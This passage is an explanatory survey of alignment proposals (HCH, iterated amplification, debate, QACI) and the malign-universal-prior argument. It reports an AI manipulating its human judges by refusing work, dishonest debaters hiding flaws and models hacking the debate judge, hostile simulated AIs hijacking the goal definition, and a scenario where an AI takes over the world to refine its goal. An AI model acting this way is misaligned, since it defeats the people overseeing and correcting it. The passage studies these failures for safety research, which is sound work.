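Suppose the person is choosing between a definition of U that gives a high value only if people flourish, which takes the AI a lot of work, and one that gives a high value whatever happens. The person compares them by simulating the AI under each. If the simulated AI refuses to do anything useful under the first definition, the person may settle for an easier one. The real AI runs the same program, so it can change what the person writes by adopting a policy of refusing, without sending them anything. In the terms used for the vault, this is influence on formation. Dai at first considered it a strong argument against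 indirect normativity, whatever the person is supposed to output.

Nesov answered that the AI can't control a program that takes no input from it. The program should output its result without taking any input, and the people inside shouldn't run the AI. They would also need to avoid running any other dangerous AI, so he saw this as part of an existing safety problem, not an additional one. Dai called this a good point.

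But Christiano expected the simulated people to let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. Nesov reconciled the two positions by separating the value of U from the people who write its definition. The AI is supposed to affect the value, because that gives it a reason to behave well, but it must not affect the people while they are deciding on the definition. They could write a rule that refers to the AI's behaviour without running the AI to see what it does.

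The separation is clear in principle but hard to maintain, because people who write a rule for a powerful AI will want to know how the AI would respond, which requires modeling it, roughly or in detail. Dai thought Christiano would treat the separation as a safety precaution that the simulated people could drop once they understood enough theory to do so safely. If so, the protection depends on the simulated people correctly judging when they know enough.

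Dai also suggested viewing the arrangement as a trade. The AI can act in our world, but its only goal is a high value of U. The simulated people decide that value and care about our world, but can't act in it. The AI might therefore build a good world in return for a high U. But a trade leaves room for hard bargaining, and each side can bargain only by predicting the other.

The predictions might also involve threats. *An argument against indirect normativity* concerns an undisclosed objection that combines Christiano's idea with "basilisks", slang for ideas that supposedly harm whoever thinks about them, typically through a threat from an imagined agent. A participant who accepts the objection as a weakness of the approach remarks that there is only one obvious way to combine the two. Presumably, the objection is that an agent the simulated people model could threaten them. They could defend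 themselves by ignoring all such threats, but they would need to adopt that policy before modelling anything that could make one.

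## A hierarchy of simulated people who consult one another

Christiano's solitary thinker has to stay sane and keep the same values for centuries. Christiano later described a judge called HCH, in which nobody thinks for longer than a fixed, short time, such as a day. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

### One question, seven people

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), first posted in 2016, defines the judge using the example of Hugh, a man with a question-answering machine. The machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer a question if he had the machine, so the imitated Hugh can consult another imitated Hugh, who can consult another, and so on. Christiano thought this definition had plenty of problems but knew no better way to specify a person's enlightened judgement precisely.

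Suppose the owner of the vault asks Hugh whether a maintenance plan is safe. The plan cuts the vault's power for 40 seconds and runs the camera on a battery in the meantime. With two questions per person and two levels below Hugh, the tree might look like this:

```
Hugh: is the plan safe?
├── Copy A: can anyone open the door during the power cut?
│   ├── Copy A1: does the lock hold without power?
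│   └── Copy A2: is there any other way to open it?
└── Copy B: does the camera keep filming?
    ├── Copy B1: how long does the battery last?
    └── Copy B2: does switching to it interrupt the picture?
```

| Person | What they see besides the question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | One page of the lock's manual | Yes, it stays shut |
| A2 | Another page of the manual | Yes, a hand crank behind an outside panel |
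| A | The step that cuts the power, and the answers from A1 and A2 | Yes, with the crank |
| B1 | The battery's specifications | Ten minutes |
| B2 | One page of the camera's manual | Yes, for two seconds |
| B | The step that switches the camera over, and the answers from B1 and B2 | Yes, apart from a two-second gap |
| Hugh | The plan, and the answers from A and B | Not unless someone guards the panel |

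Hugh never opens a manual, and A2 doesn't know that the question concerns a diamond. The verdict also depends on A thinking to ask about other ways in. If A had asked only about the lock, Hugh would have approved the plan.

With b questions per person and n levels, counting Hugh as the first, the tree contains (bⁿ − 1)/(b − 1) people, which is seven here. With ten questions each, three levels need 111 people, five need 11,111 and ten need 1,111,111,111. If each person works for a day, the people in the ten-level tree do about three million years of thinking in total.

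In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader asked what a tree of that size could achieve. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could also pass one another references to material they hadn't read. He added that most people are less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

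The research organisation Ought describes a stronger version in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Hugh can send follow-up questions to a copy he has already consulted, or go back to an earlier state of that copy and ask something different. He can also pass on a reference to a copy so that someone else can question it. Real volunteers can't reproduce this exactly, because they can't return to how they were before they read a message.

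### Questions that lead back to themselves

If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the copies below him do the same and nobody ever answers, so each person has to ask something easier than what they were asked. *Implementing our considered judgment*, an essay on the website Arbital about a closely related scheme, gives the example of deciding whether White can win from a given chess position. Hugh lists White's possible moves and asks a copy about the position after each. If White can win from any of them, the answer is yes. The copies do the same until they reach checkmate, so a mediocre player could judge any position perfectly, given enough levels.

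But chess positions can repeat, so the answer for one position may depend on a second, whose answer depends on the first. Several sets of answers may then be consistent. The essay gives a worse example, a "virus" answer that makes anyone who reads it give the same answer to whatever question they were working on. Answering every question with the virus would then also satisfy the definition. According to the essay, this extreme case is unlikely because people can answer some questions directly. It suggests checking each step very carefully, or allowing only questions that can't lead back to themselves. When a reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* raised the same problem, Christiano agreed that the definition can have several solutions and said he wouldn't count on any method to find a good one by luck.

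### Why short lives limit drift

Every copy starts as the same person on the same day. A copy that becomes bored or resentful after eight hours has little time left to act on it, and the next copy starts without those feelings. Only the written questions and answers pass from one copy to another.

Rare lapses still matter in a large tree. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A tree of 1.1 billion copies would then contain about 1,100 with that urge. If Hugh puts each question to three copies and accepts the majority answer, an urge that strikes at random corrupts the majority about three times in a trillion. Christiano calls this kind of combination reliability amplification and thinks it is probably possible.

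Repetition doesn't help against an argument that would persuade any copy to sabotage the work, because if ten copies read it, all ten will become saboteurs. The tree may therefore replace the danger of slow drift with the danger of such an argument.

### Training a model to stand in for the tree

Nobody can run a billion copies of Hugh, but a training method called iterated amplification is meant to approximate the tree one level at a time. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, explained it on the podcast AXRP (2021). A developer trains a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then takes on a larger task and gives parts of it to that model, and a second model learns to imitate the two working together. The second model stands in for a tree with two levels. The person then works with the second model, a third model learns from them, and so on.

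In the ten-question example, the tenth model would stand in for 1.1 billion people, but each of its training examples would need only a day's work from one person and ten answers from the ninth model. This assumes that each model imitates faithfully, since later models would learn the earlier ones' mistakes.

*Humans Consulting HCH* distinguishes two versions of this hierarchy. In one, a model predicts what a person would say after consulting the model. In the other, called max-HCH, reinforcement learning trains a model to produce the answer that the person, again with the model's help, rates highest. Neither can be more capable than its underlying learning algorithm. Christiano's intuition was that max-HCH could probably match the algorithm's abilities and that the predictive version probably couldn't. But max-HCH brings back the search for high scores, and with it the exploitation of the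 judge's errors, because a person can still make mistakes with a model's help.

A safer design might maximise the score that the full, ideal tree would give. Arbital's version of *Humans consulting HCH* describes this as much more likely to produce good actions than max-HCH. But nobody can find out what those scores would be, so a system cannot be trained on them by ordinary methods.

### Pieces small enough to be safe

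The tree can be a trustworthy judge only if two assumptions hold. The first, called the factored cognition hypothesis, is that people can split hard questions into pieces that a person can answer in the time allowed. The second is that no piece corrupts the person who reads it.

Christiano treats the second assumption as a security problem. He defines an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating, for example by convincing them to lie to the person who asked. Security amplification means combining people into a group that is harder to attack than any of them alone. He proposed doing this through meta-execution, in which each person sees only a small part of the input and passes on a summary or a reference.

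*Universality and security amplification* sketches why this might work. Let µ(Q) be the chance that a person told to invent a question at random, by some harmless method, would come up with Q. The complexity of Q is then

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

so a question that people would invent often is simple, and one that nobody would stumble on is complex. Suppose the simplest attack on a single person has complexity k_A, and people can break every question into pieces simpler than k_A. All the pieces are then safe to read, even if the original question contained an attack. An attacker would have to find something more complex that survives the splitting. Repeating the process with groups made of groups should push the simplest attack further out of reach.

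For this to work, a piece must be simpler than the question it came from. For example, the piece "When did this happen?" could have come from asking whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. The more questions a piece could have come from, the more often people would arrive at it. Christiano calculates that if each question has 16 pieces, each piece must leave out about 5 bits of information about the original question, enough to leave a reader with 32 equally likely questions it could have come from.

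Christiano also estimates how much testing would be practical. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds for a working year would produce about 2 million. If they tried to find attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by chance. He therefore thinks a team could test whether 10⁸ random questions contain an attack, and he would feel fairly safe relying on a careful person to withstand that many. He would feel unsafe with 10³⁰. Those numbers are about 27 and 100 bits in the formula's units, and he doesn't know where between them attacks would begin.

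These are intuitions about a quantity that nobody has measured, and Christiano says his definition of complexity can't be the right one. An AI searching for an attack also wouldn't pick questions at random. The argument works only if splitting a question removes whatever the AI put into it, which is difficult if the AI knows how people will split it.

### What small pieces lose

Dividing a task into small pieces for safety can make the group less capable. In an example from Wei Dai, someone who speaks French and English can translate a sentence but can't explain how. They can use this skill only when they read the sentence. If nobody may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. If the pieces are even smaller, the group may end up knowing no French and recommending a dictionary instead of translating.

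Christiano accepts the loss. His group would consist of people who can answer only the billion or so most common questions, and he hopes that enough of them could still work out anything else by using the world around them, including human experts. If so, a huge table of simple questions and answers would be enough for sophisticated reasoning, provided someone consulted it often enough. Whether such a table exists is an open question. Consulting an expert could also expose the group to harmful text again, so the group would have to weigh the benefit against the risk.

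The process may not work at all below some minimum level of ability. *Implementing our considered judgment* points out that a four-year-old who could consult copies of herself would still have poor views on political economy. The essay expresses the hope that adults are above the threshold because they know to ask questions such as "How should I approach this?". But a wiser being might find an adult's tree of consultations as inadequate as an adult finds the child's.

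Christiano tried meta-execution in a programming project and became more optimistic about it, though he was unsure whether it was a practical way to write programs. He later concluded that meta-execution can't provide security amplification on its own, but he still found the general approach plausible.

### A bureaucracy that nobody understands

Yudkowsky's main objection, in a 2018 exchange with Christiano, is that good people don't necessarily make a good system. He compares the tree to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules and produces fluent Chinese replies. The man's taste in food has no effect on what the room orders from a restaurant. Similarly, the good values of a copy who sees one page of a manual can't influence a plan the copy doesn't understand.

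Yudkowsky's test case is Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that requires calculus. Suppose each copy knows only arithmetic and can learn algebra in a day. He doesn't see how such copies could invent the technique unless they were blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program. That program could be an AI with aims of its own, and no copy would understand it well enough to notice.

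Christiano replied that he wasn't claiming a system is safe just because its parts are. He thought misbehaviour came from particular kinds of optimisation. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't optimise in those ways, combine them without introducing such optimisation, and repeat. He thought the disagreement was about whether thinking can be divided into small pieces, and wanted to settle it by experiment on simple tasks. But he accepted that a group of well-meaning agents can carry out harmful optimisation, and that the method would then fail.

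Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* had described how this could happen by accident. One copy asks, "What does the user want?" and gets a description of the user's values. It then asks, "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Each question sounds harmless, but together they start a search for whatever scores highest on a description that may be wrong. The tree now contains an optimiser that no member intended and that may have no reason to accept correction. Christiano thinks that common sense won't be enough and that the people involved would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause this.

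Patterns of argument could also compete inside the tree. If some get copied from answer to answer more than others, the tree selects for whatever spreads, and a pattern could eventually pursue goals of its own. Christiano thinks further amplification can probably solve this problem, but he calls it complicated and confusing. These dangers don't require an attack from outside, so keeping the AI's messages away from the copies wouldn't prevent them.

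### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A judge might not need to inspect the whole tree. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue over an answer and a person decides who wins. The debaters break the argument into parts, then break down whichever part they dispute, until they reach a claim small enough for the person to check. If one debater can always find the flaw in a bad argument, the person can judge an enormous argument by checking one small claim. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this matters because an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version that people can follow is too long for the AI to write out.

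*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) tested debate on physics problems, with people in every role. Judges had to pass a test of attention and critical reasoning, and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would have to rely on the debate. The early rounds exposed several tricks, such as making a vague statement and deciding later what it meant. Changes to the rules dealt with those, but a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

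A version in formal logic shows how easily this can happen. The debater wants to defend a false statement, F, and picks an unrelated statement, A, that is as likely to be true as not. The debater claims "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false, and a judge who follows a random path through the argument will miss it 1,023 times out of 1,024.

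The honest debater may be certain that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show which step is false. For example, computers can quickly establish that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that the number is prime by claiming that it has no factor below some point and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but showing which one would require information about the factors that nobody can feasibly obtain.

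Judges can't simply reject long arguments in which every step matters, because honest arguments often have this form too. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments as trees, and the debaters had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident in individual claims for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

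As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics problem they studied. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so the trick may be less general than it seemed. The same problem arises in iterated amplification. A model may split a question into parts it can't answer, and the split may look good unless someone expands the whole tree. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it.

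### Probabilities instead of a pointed finger

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
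2. The prover claims that this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the original question, the prover gains when it moved in the direction the prover named and loses when it moved the other way.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat the process with the estimator's probability for it.
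5. At the last level, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1, and the prover earns little. If the prover then splits that subclaim into ten more to hide any error in it, the estimator's error shrinks to 0.01. The prover has to show where the estimator is wrong, so it gains little from a flaw it can't find.

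The guarantee for honest provers depends on stability. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. In an example from the paper, two thirds of studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Overturning that conclusion requires discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten essential steps has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step could make the proof certain to fail.

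The theorem compares the prover's expected payoffs over d rounds of splitting:

honest prover's payoff ≥ 1/ρᵈ⁺¹

any prover's payoff ≤ P(correct answer)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

The lower bound applies to almost all questions, whatever the estimator does. It requires a stable argument and a prover that can correctly answer every subquestion that comes up. The upper bound is an average over questions and holds even for unstable arguments, provided the estimator responds well. η is a margin that the estimator can shrink with more computing power. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/256, or about 0.004, while one that always lies earns at most η. Training that rewards the prover should therefore favour correct answers if η is much smaller than 0.004.

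When an argument is unstable, the protocol errs towards rejecting it, so it may reject a correct mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such proofs with software and using debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

The objection about computation is harder to dismiss. The upper bound on the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, while an argument with three rounds of splitting has only 1,000 claims at the bottom, which a judge could check directly. A real estimator might need far less computation. But the proof constructs its estimator using the true answers, so it shows only that a good estimator exists, not that training would find one. The first version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three researchers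 found and corrected before joining as authors.

The theorem assumes that the final human judgement is correct, so it offers no protection if people make systematic mistakes or if a subclaim corrupts the person who reads it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors, and information that debaters might hide in their subclaims, as problems for later protocols. In their July 2026 revision, they still describe how to apply the theory when training language models as the central empirical question.

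Early results from debate training in general are mixed. A research update from the same month, which links to *Debate update*, reports that reinforcement learning on debate games made models' proposed answers more accurate, but that the models also hacked the judge.

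## A past question and answer replayed with other questions

In 2022 Tamsin Leake proposed QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, which identifies a person by two files on their computer. Christiano's 2012 definition uses data from the person's brain instead, and HCH relies on a machine that imitates a person. Leake and Persson published a detailed mathematical version of QACI in 2023 at Orthogonal, an organisation that works on the theory of AI alignment.

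A program on a researcher's computer fills a file, called the question, with perhaps a gigabyte of random data from sources such as a webcam. The researcher works for an interval, such as a day or a week, and then saves a second file, called the answer. The AI does nothing until it has the answer. Its goal then refers to what the answer file would have contained if the question file had contained something else, such as "What should the utility function be?" followed by enough spaces to fill the gigabyte.

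The question the researcher really receives is a gigabyte of noise, and her real answer hardly matters. That much noise is very unlikely to occur twice, so the file identifies one computer, one week and one researcher. Once the AI knows which person the goal concerns, it can learn about her by any means, so it doesn't have to infer her values from the files. She understands the scheme beforehand, so if she opens the file and finds an English sentence, she can conclude that she is in one of the imagined intervals and that her answer will matter.

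Orthogonal calls the wider approach formal-goal alignment and divides it into two jobs: writing a fully mathematical goal that would lead to a good world if pursued, and designing an AI that takes such a goal as input and pursues it. Orthogonal wants the goal in mathematics because a formula keeps its meaning even if the AI revises its concepts as it learns. If the goal instead referred to the AI's current concept of a diamond, a better model might contain nothing that matches.

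### Finding a file among all possible worlds

A formula can't point at a computer on a desk. Leake and Persson therefore start with every universe that a program could generate, and give simpler ones more weight. To find the question file q in a universe, they consider all pairs of programs f and g that can take a state of the world apart and put it back together:

f(world) = (q, everything else)

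g(q′, everything else) = the world with q′ in place of q

The replacement q′ must be as long as q, which is why the English question needs all those spaces. Many pairs of programs will fit, most of them useless. One pair might change the file on the disk but not the text already on the screen, so that the researcher reads the old question. Another might change the file and the researcher's childhood too. Leake and Persson give each pair a weight, which in simplified form is

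weight(f, g) = simplicity of f and g × shared past ÷ running time of f and g

The shared past measures how much history the altered world has in common with the original, averaged over possible replacement files. It counts against the pair that changes her childhood. The formula suggested for simplicity adds up 1/(2^L × (n + 1))² over all programs that produce the object, where L is a program's length in bits and n is the number of steps it takes. Each extra bit divides a program's weight by four, and so does doubling a long running time.

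The answer is harder to find than the question because nobody knows its contents in advance. Leake and Persson solve this with a signature. The researcher runs a calculation, designed to require a lot of computation, on her answer and the question combined, and saves the result in front of the answer. The definition then searches the future of the altered world for any file whose signature fits q′. Noise has practically no chance of passing this test. However, a pair of programs that calculated signatures itself could still produce an answer nobody wrote, and Leake and Persson don't yet have a formal way to exclude such pairs.

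The first imagined question is a request such as "return a good scoring of actions". The definition reads the answer as mathematics and evaluates it to a function u, which gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1. The AI's goal is to choose an action with a high overall score:

score(a) = Σ weight × u(a)

The sum covers every universe and every way of locating the files in it, and the weights add up to 1. The AI takes only a single action, but that action can be to run the AI again with new inputs.

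Spurious locations can sway this average more easily than they could sway a vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real researcher's function gives plan A 0.9 and plan B 0.2, while every spurious location gives A 0 and B 1. If the real locations hold a share w of the weight, A scores 0.9w and B scores 0.2w + (1 − w). A wins only if w is above 59%, rather than the 50% a vote would require, because the spurious function's scores are more extreme. Leake and Persson are considering a bargaining rule instead of the average, to make it harder for some scoring functions to threaten others. An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, mentions the further danger that useless locations could return enough garbage to drown out the real one.

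### A long deliberation made of short intervals

A week is too short to work out what an AI should do with the world. But the researcher's answer can be any mathematical expression, and the expression can include another use of QACI:

```
QACI("What should the utility function be?")
  = QACI("Second week. My notes so far: ...")
  = QACI("Third week. My notes so far: ...")
  ...
  = a finished utility function
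```

The same researcher starts each round in the same week and knows nothing about earlier rounds except what is in the file. A gigabyte holds about a billion characters, so she can pass on a library of notes, or software that later rounds improve. A million week-long rounds amount to about 19,000 years of work. The rounds can also branch, so she could ask for fifty separate chains that start from different ideas, then one round that compares their results. Leake also suggests longer intervals and larger groups of people.

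Compared with HCH, each participant has more time and better tools, and a group could include specialists. But even rare accidents make a long chain unreliable. If in one round in a million the researcher is killed, or spills coffee on the keyboard and saves gibberish, a chain of a million rounds has only a 37% chance of finishing without a mishap. Leake's remedy is to put 1,000 slightly different versions of the question to 1,000 copies and filter out missing or garbled answers. This handles accidents but, as in HCH, not a bad idea that most copies find convincing. Leake offers no remedy for ideas that spread from file to file, but thinks they are unlikely enough that the plan is still promising.

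### How far the past protects the judge

Leake argues that the AI can't corrupt this judge because the researcher's interval ended before the AI began. This is right for the real interval. If the AI overwrites the answer file or bribes the researcher next month, that doesn't change what she would have written last week. The design blocks tampering without relying on security measures that a capable AI could defeat.

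It does so only if the formula selects last week. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* notes that its search covers the whole history of the world, including the future, so an intelligent adversary could later set up many computers with the same question file and cooperative people to answer it. Leake and Persson's version requires the question to come before a second set of data, which the designers record just before they launch the AI. Among the moments when f and g work, it also keeps only those with the highest weight in time, which should favour the original file over later fakes.

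Unlike the real week, the imagined weeks never happened, and the researcher in one of them has read a different file and may do things the real one never did. She might write an AI to help her, or simulate the AI she is meant to instruct. The simulated AI could then influence her through its behaviour, as in Christiano's scheme. One reader described a case in which someone else in an imagined week builds a hostile AI, which realises that it is in an imagined week and writes its own goal into the answer file. Leake could only hope that this wouldn't happen during the chosen interval. A week from before powerful AI existed would be safer, but the chain can still produce a powerful AI if the researcher passes code from round to round.

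The AI could also do damage while it estimates the answer, even though the question and answer are in the past. In Leake's story of how the plan might succeed, the AI hacks the internet, takes over the world and turns large uninhabited areas into computers, all to make better guesses about the final utility function. It also scans the researcher's brain. When a reader asked why the AI would be careful, Leake gave much the same answer as Christiano, that it would guess from the start that its human user probably dislikes destruction. Wei Dai's objection to that answer applies here too. Another commenter feared that the AI would instead never act, because it couldn't be sure which actions its goal favours.

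### What is missing

QACI is still only a definition. Leake and Persson thought their 2023 version had most of the critical details, but they left open the rule for combining scores and described the signature calculation only by the properties it should have. No later version seems to have replaced it.

Counterfactuals are another weak point, because later rounds depend on increasingly strange events, such as a webcam producing a gigabyte of well-organised research notes. A reader asked whether "what would have happened" has a definite meaning in such cases. Leake answered that the formula does define it, though perhaps wrongly. That is true, but only partly reassuring if the AI will pursue whatever the formula picks out.

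The larger gap is that present training methods don't let developers give an AI an arbitrary mathematical goal, and Orthogonal accepts that someone would have to design a new kind of system. Some critics of QACI consider this the hard part and doubt that people who had solved it would still need such an elaborate goal. A defender replied that finding a goal that would lead to a good future if pursued is progress, even if nobody can yet build anything to pursue it. Orthogonal doesn't expect to succeed in most possible futures, and perhaps not even in 10% of them, but it believes that its plan worked in most of the futures where humanity survives.

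### Intelligent beings inside the prior

QACI and the 2012 definition both use simplicity to decide which explanation of their data is right. The simulator in Christiano's 2011 warning could exploit this by changing the simulated person's surroundings and controlling their answers without the person noticing. Christiano turned this into a general argument about the universal prior in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016).

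The universal prior gives every program a weight proportional to 2^−K, where K is the program's length in bits. The probability of a string of data is the total weight of the programs that print it. A program that is n bits shorter than another gets 2^n times the weight. When two programs have both matched the data so far but disagree about what comes next, the shorter one has 67% of their combined weight in the prediction if it is one bit shorter, and 99.9% if it is ten bits shorter.

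Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) describes short programs that could predict what a particular person types next. One program could simulate the person and their room. Another could simulate the universe from its beginning and read off the typing. The second may well be shorter, because the early universe is simpler to describe than a room, and the Solomonoff prior does not penalize long running times. A third program could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and broadcast what the person types.

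The inhabitants of that other universe might do this to gain influence. Xu gives an example with humanity in their role. The prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could choose what it prints by moving iron. That program is too complicated to have much weight, but a civilisation could work out which simple programs print the state of some part of its universe, and arrange that part to match the data that someone elsewhere is trying to predict. The civilisation would make such a program predict correctly for as long as necessary to keep the program's weight, then change the prediction when someone was about to act on it.

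A program that predicts honestly and then switches to lying need not be longer than one that only predicts honestly. It contains only the laws of a simple universe, and the plan to deceive develops inside that universe, as plans do among people, so the switch isn't written into the program.

Xu estimates how short such a program could be by using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Programmers competing to write the rule in as little code as possible have reduced it to about 4 bytes of real information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for choosing which cell to read, and rounds the total up to 16. Nobody knows whether such a small pattern would produce intelligence, so he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He thinks the data surrounding an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of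 information. That leaves an attacker's program plenty of room to describe a universe whose inhabitants care about that decision.

The honest program has to describe where the relevant data are in our universe. The attackers can save some of this description by concentrating on data that matter. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion of the universes in which someone uses such a prior, and about one in a thousand decisions within those. Ignoring the rest multiplies their weight on the decisions they care about by between a billion and a trillion, which is equivalent to shortening their description by 30 to 40 bits.

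The random file in QACI is practically impossible to guess, but it doesn't keep these attackers out, because an exact simulation of our world contains the same file, researcher and week. Leake and Persson mention such "hijacked sims" and haven't found a way to exclude them. *Some problems with making induction benign*, an essay on possible remedies, describes the same attack on a predictor of what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room.

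Xu suggests the argument may not matter in practice, because the universal prior is so hard to compute. That is less reassuring for QACI, which puts a simplicity prior into the goal itself. The better the AI became at estimating its goal, the more accurately it would serve whoever controls most of the prior's weight. Xu considers a very similar case, in which a desperate humanity uses the prior to construct a utility function for the entire future. No decision would be more worth influencing, and he expects the utility function would probably represent some simulated universe. If that universe's inhabitants were willing to trade with others, the function might include some fraction of human values.

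### Cohen's reply

Michael Cohen disputed the conclusion in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021), and Christiano debated it with him in the comments. Cohen accepts that concentrating on important decisions saves bits. But he argues that a program can do this directly, by running through possible universes and predicting only data that matter to someone's important decisions. Such a program contains no civilisation with its own plans, so nothing in it would deliberately make false predictions. The attackers prevail only if describing them takes fewer bits than describing this program.

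Cohen offered rough estimates. Each range is where he thought his estimate would probably (with 50% confidence) end up after another hour's thought.

| What the program has to specify | Estimate, in bits | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligent beings emerge | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The output hasn't started before they are ready | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| They guess correctly which output they control | 40 | 18 to 150 |
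| They decide to predict data behind important decisions | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| They decide to lie at the right moment | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Total for the attackers | 96 | 47 to 277 |
| The honest shortcut | 30 | 18 to 100 |

On these estimates, the honest shortcut is 66 bits shorter and has about 70 billion billion times the weight. During the discussion, Cohen lowered the third figure to 25, which still leaves the shortcut 51 bits shorter. But at the ends of his original ranges that most favour the attackers, they would need 47 bits and the shortcut 100, making the attackers 53 bits shorter.

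Christiano objected that the shortcut has to define an "important decision", which he thought would take a lot of code. He thought a program that searches universes for a conspicuous signal, deliberately set up by a civilisation that wants to be found, would almost certainly be shorter. Cohen's first impression was that the two differed by at most 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also noted that the two rows about the attackers' decisions add up to 20 bits, which implies that only about one civilisation in a million would try. He found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible.

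The disagreement matters a great deal for QACI, where small differences in length decide the outcome. In the earlier example, the real researcher needed 59% of the weight, a lead of about half a bit over a single rival, whereas Cohen and Christiano's estimates could easily be wrong by fifty bits.

### Whether the attack would work in practice

Another defence relies on evidence. Given enough data, the universal prior predicts about as well as the best program for the world it is in, so attackers who keep lying lose weight in the prediction. But this doesn't prevent one well-timed lie. The guarantee also assumes that predictions don't affect what happens next, but they do when people use them to make decisions. QACI is especially vulnerable because nobody will ever observe what the researcher wrote in a week that didn't happen.

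In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains that he used to reject the attack because he thought that if the best available reasoning implies we may be in a simulation, we should take that possibility seriously. He now thinks the prior is mistaken, because it has no built-in expectation that a computer inside the universe is doing the predicting. It therefore gives data from a robot's camera no more probability than data from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. The honest program has to be longer to specify the robot. The attackers' program can leave out much of this specification, because they would only bother to simulate places where someone makes decisions.

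Wei Dai argued to Wyeth that the attackers could win through the number of simulations they run. If a civilisation can run a trillion simulations of our planet, and each has about the same weight as the real one, the simulations together outweigh it by a factor of a trillion, or about 40 bits. This requires each copy to be about as easy to specify as the original, since needing 40 more bits to specify a particular copy would cancel the advantage.

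Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign" in practice, because the attackers have to meet so many conditions. Their universe must be simple, yet produce intelligent life fairly early and offer enough computing power to simulate others. Its inhabitants must care strongly about influencing universes they can never visit, and they may have to coordinate with rival attackers. The attackers also lose weight as important moments pass without interference.

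Others disagree about what the argument is about. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the universal prior isn't essential and the worry applies more generally to an AI that people consult for predictions. If so, replacing the prior wouldn't be enough. The blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024) that the argument had never made sense to him. LessWrong's index *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025, which don't converge on an answer.

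### Proposed remedies

One remedy is a speed prior, which penalises a program's running time as well as its length. In the version Xu describes, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty. An attackers' universe that had to run a million times as long as the honest program would lose 20 bits, less than the 30 to 40 the attackers may gain by concentrating on important decisions. Leake and Persson's suggested measure of simplicity already includes a penalty of this kind. A heavier penalty might also exclude the true hypothesis, since simulating our own universe takes an enormous number of steps. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has also argued that a fast program can contain or produce slower ones with their own aims.

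Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, first posted in 2019, applies a related idea to a whole AI system. The AI works with a human operator in a sealed room, and it earns no further reward in a session once the operator leaves. Its prior penalises explanations that need a lot of memory, on the assumption that keeping track of the outside world takes more memory than keeping track of the room alone. Given this and other assumptions, Cohen proves that the AI eventually has no motive to seek power outside the room. Christiano doubted the value of such a proof, because it covers only the long run and assumes that nothing goes irreversibly wrong before then. A long-run guarantee may not help QACI, whose AI might have to get its goal right in a single action.

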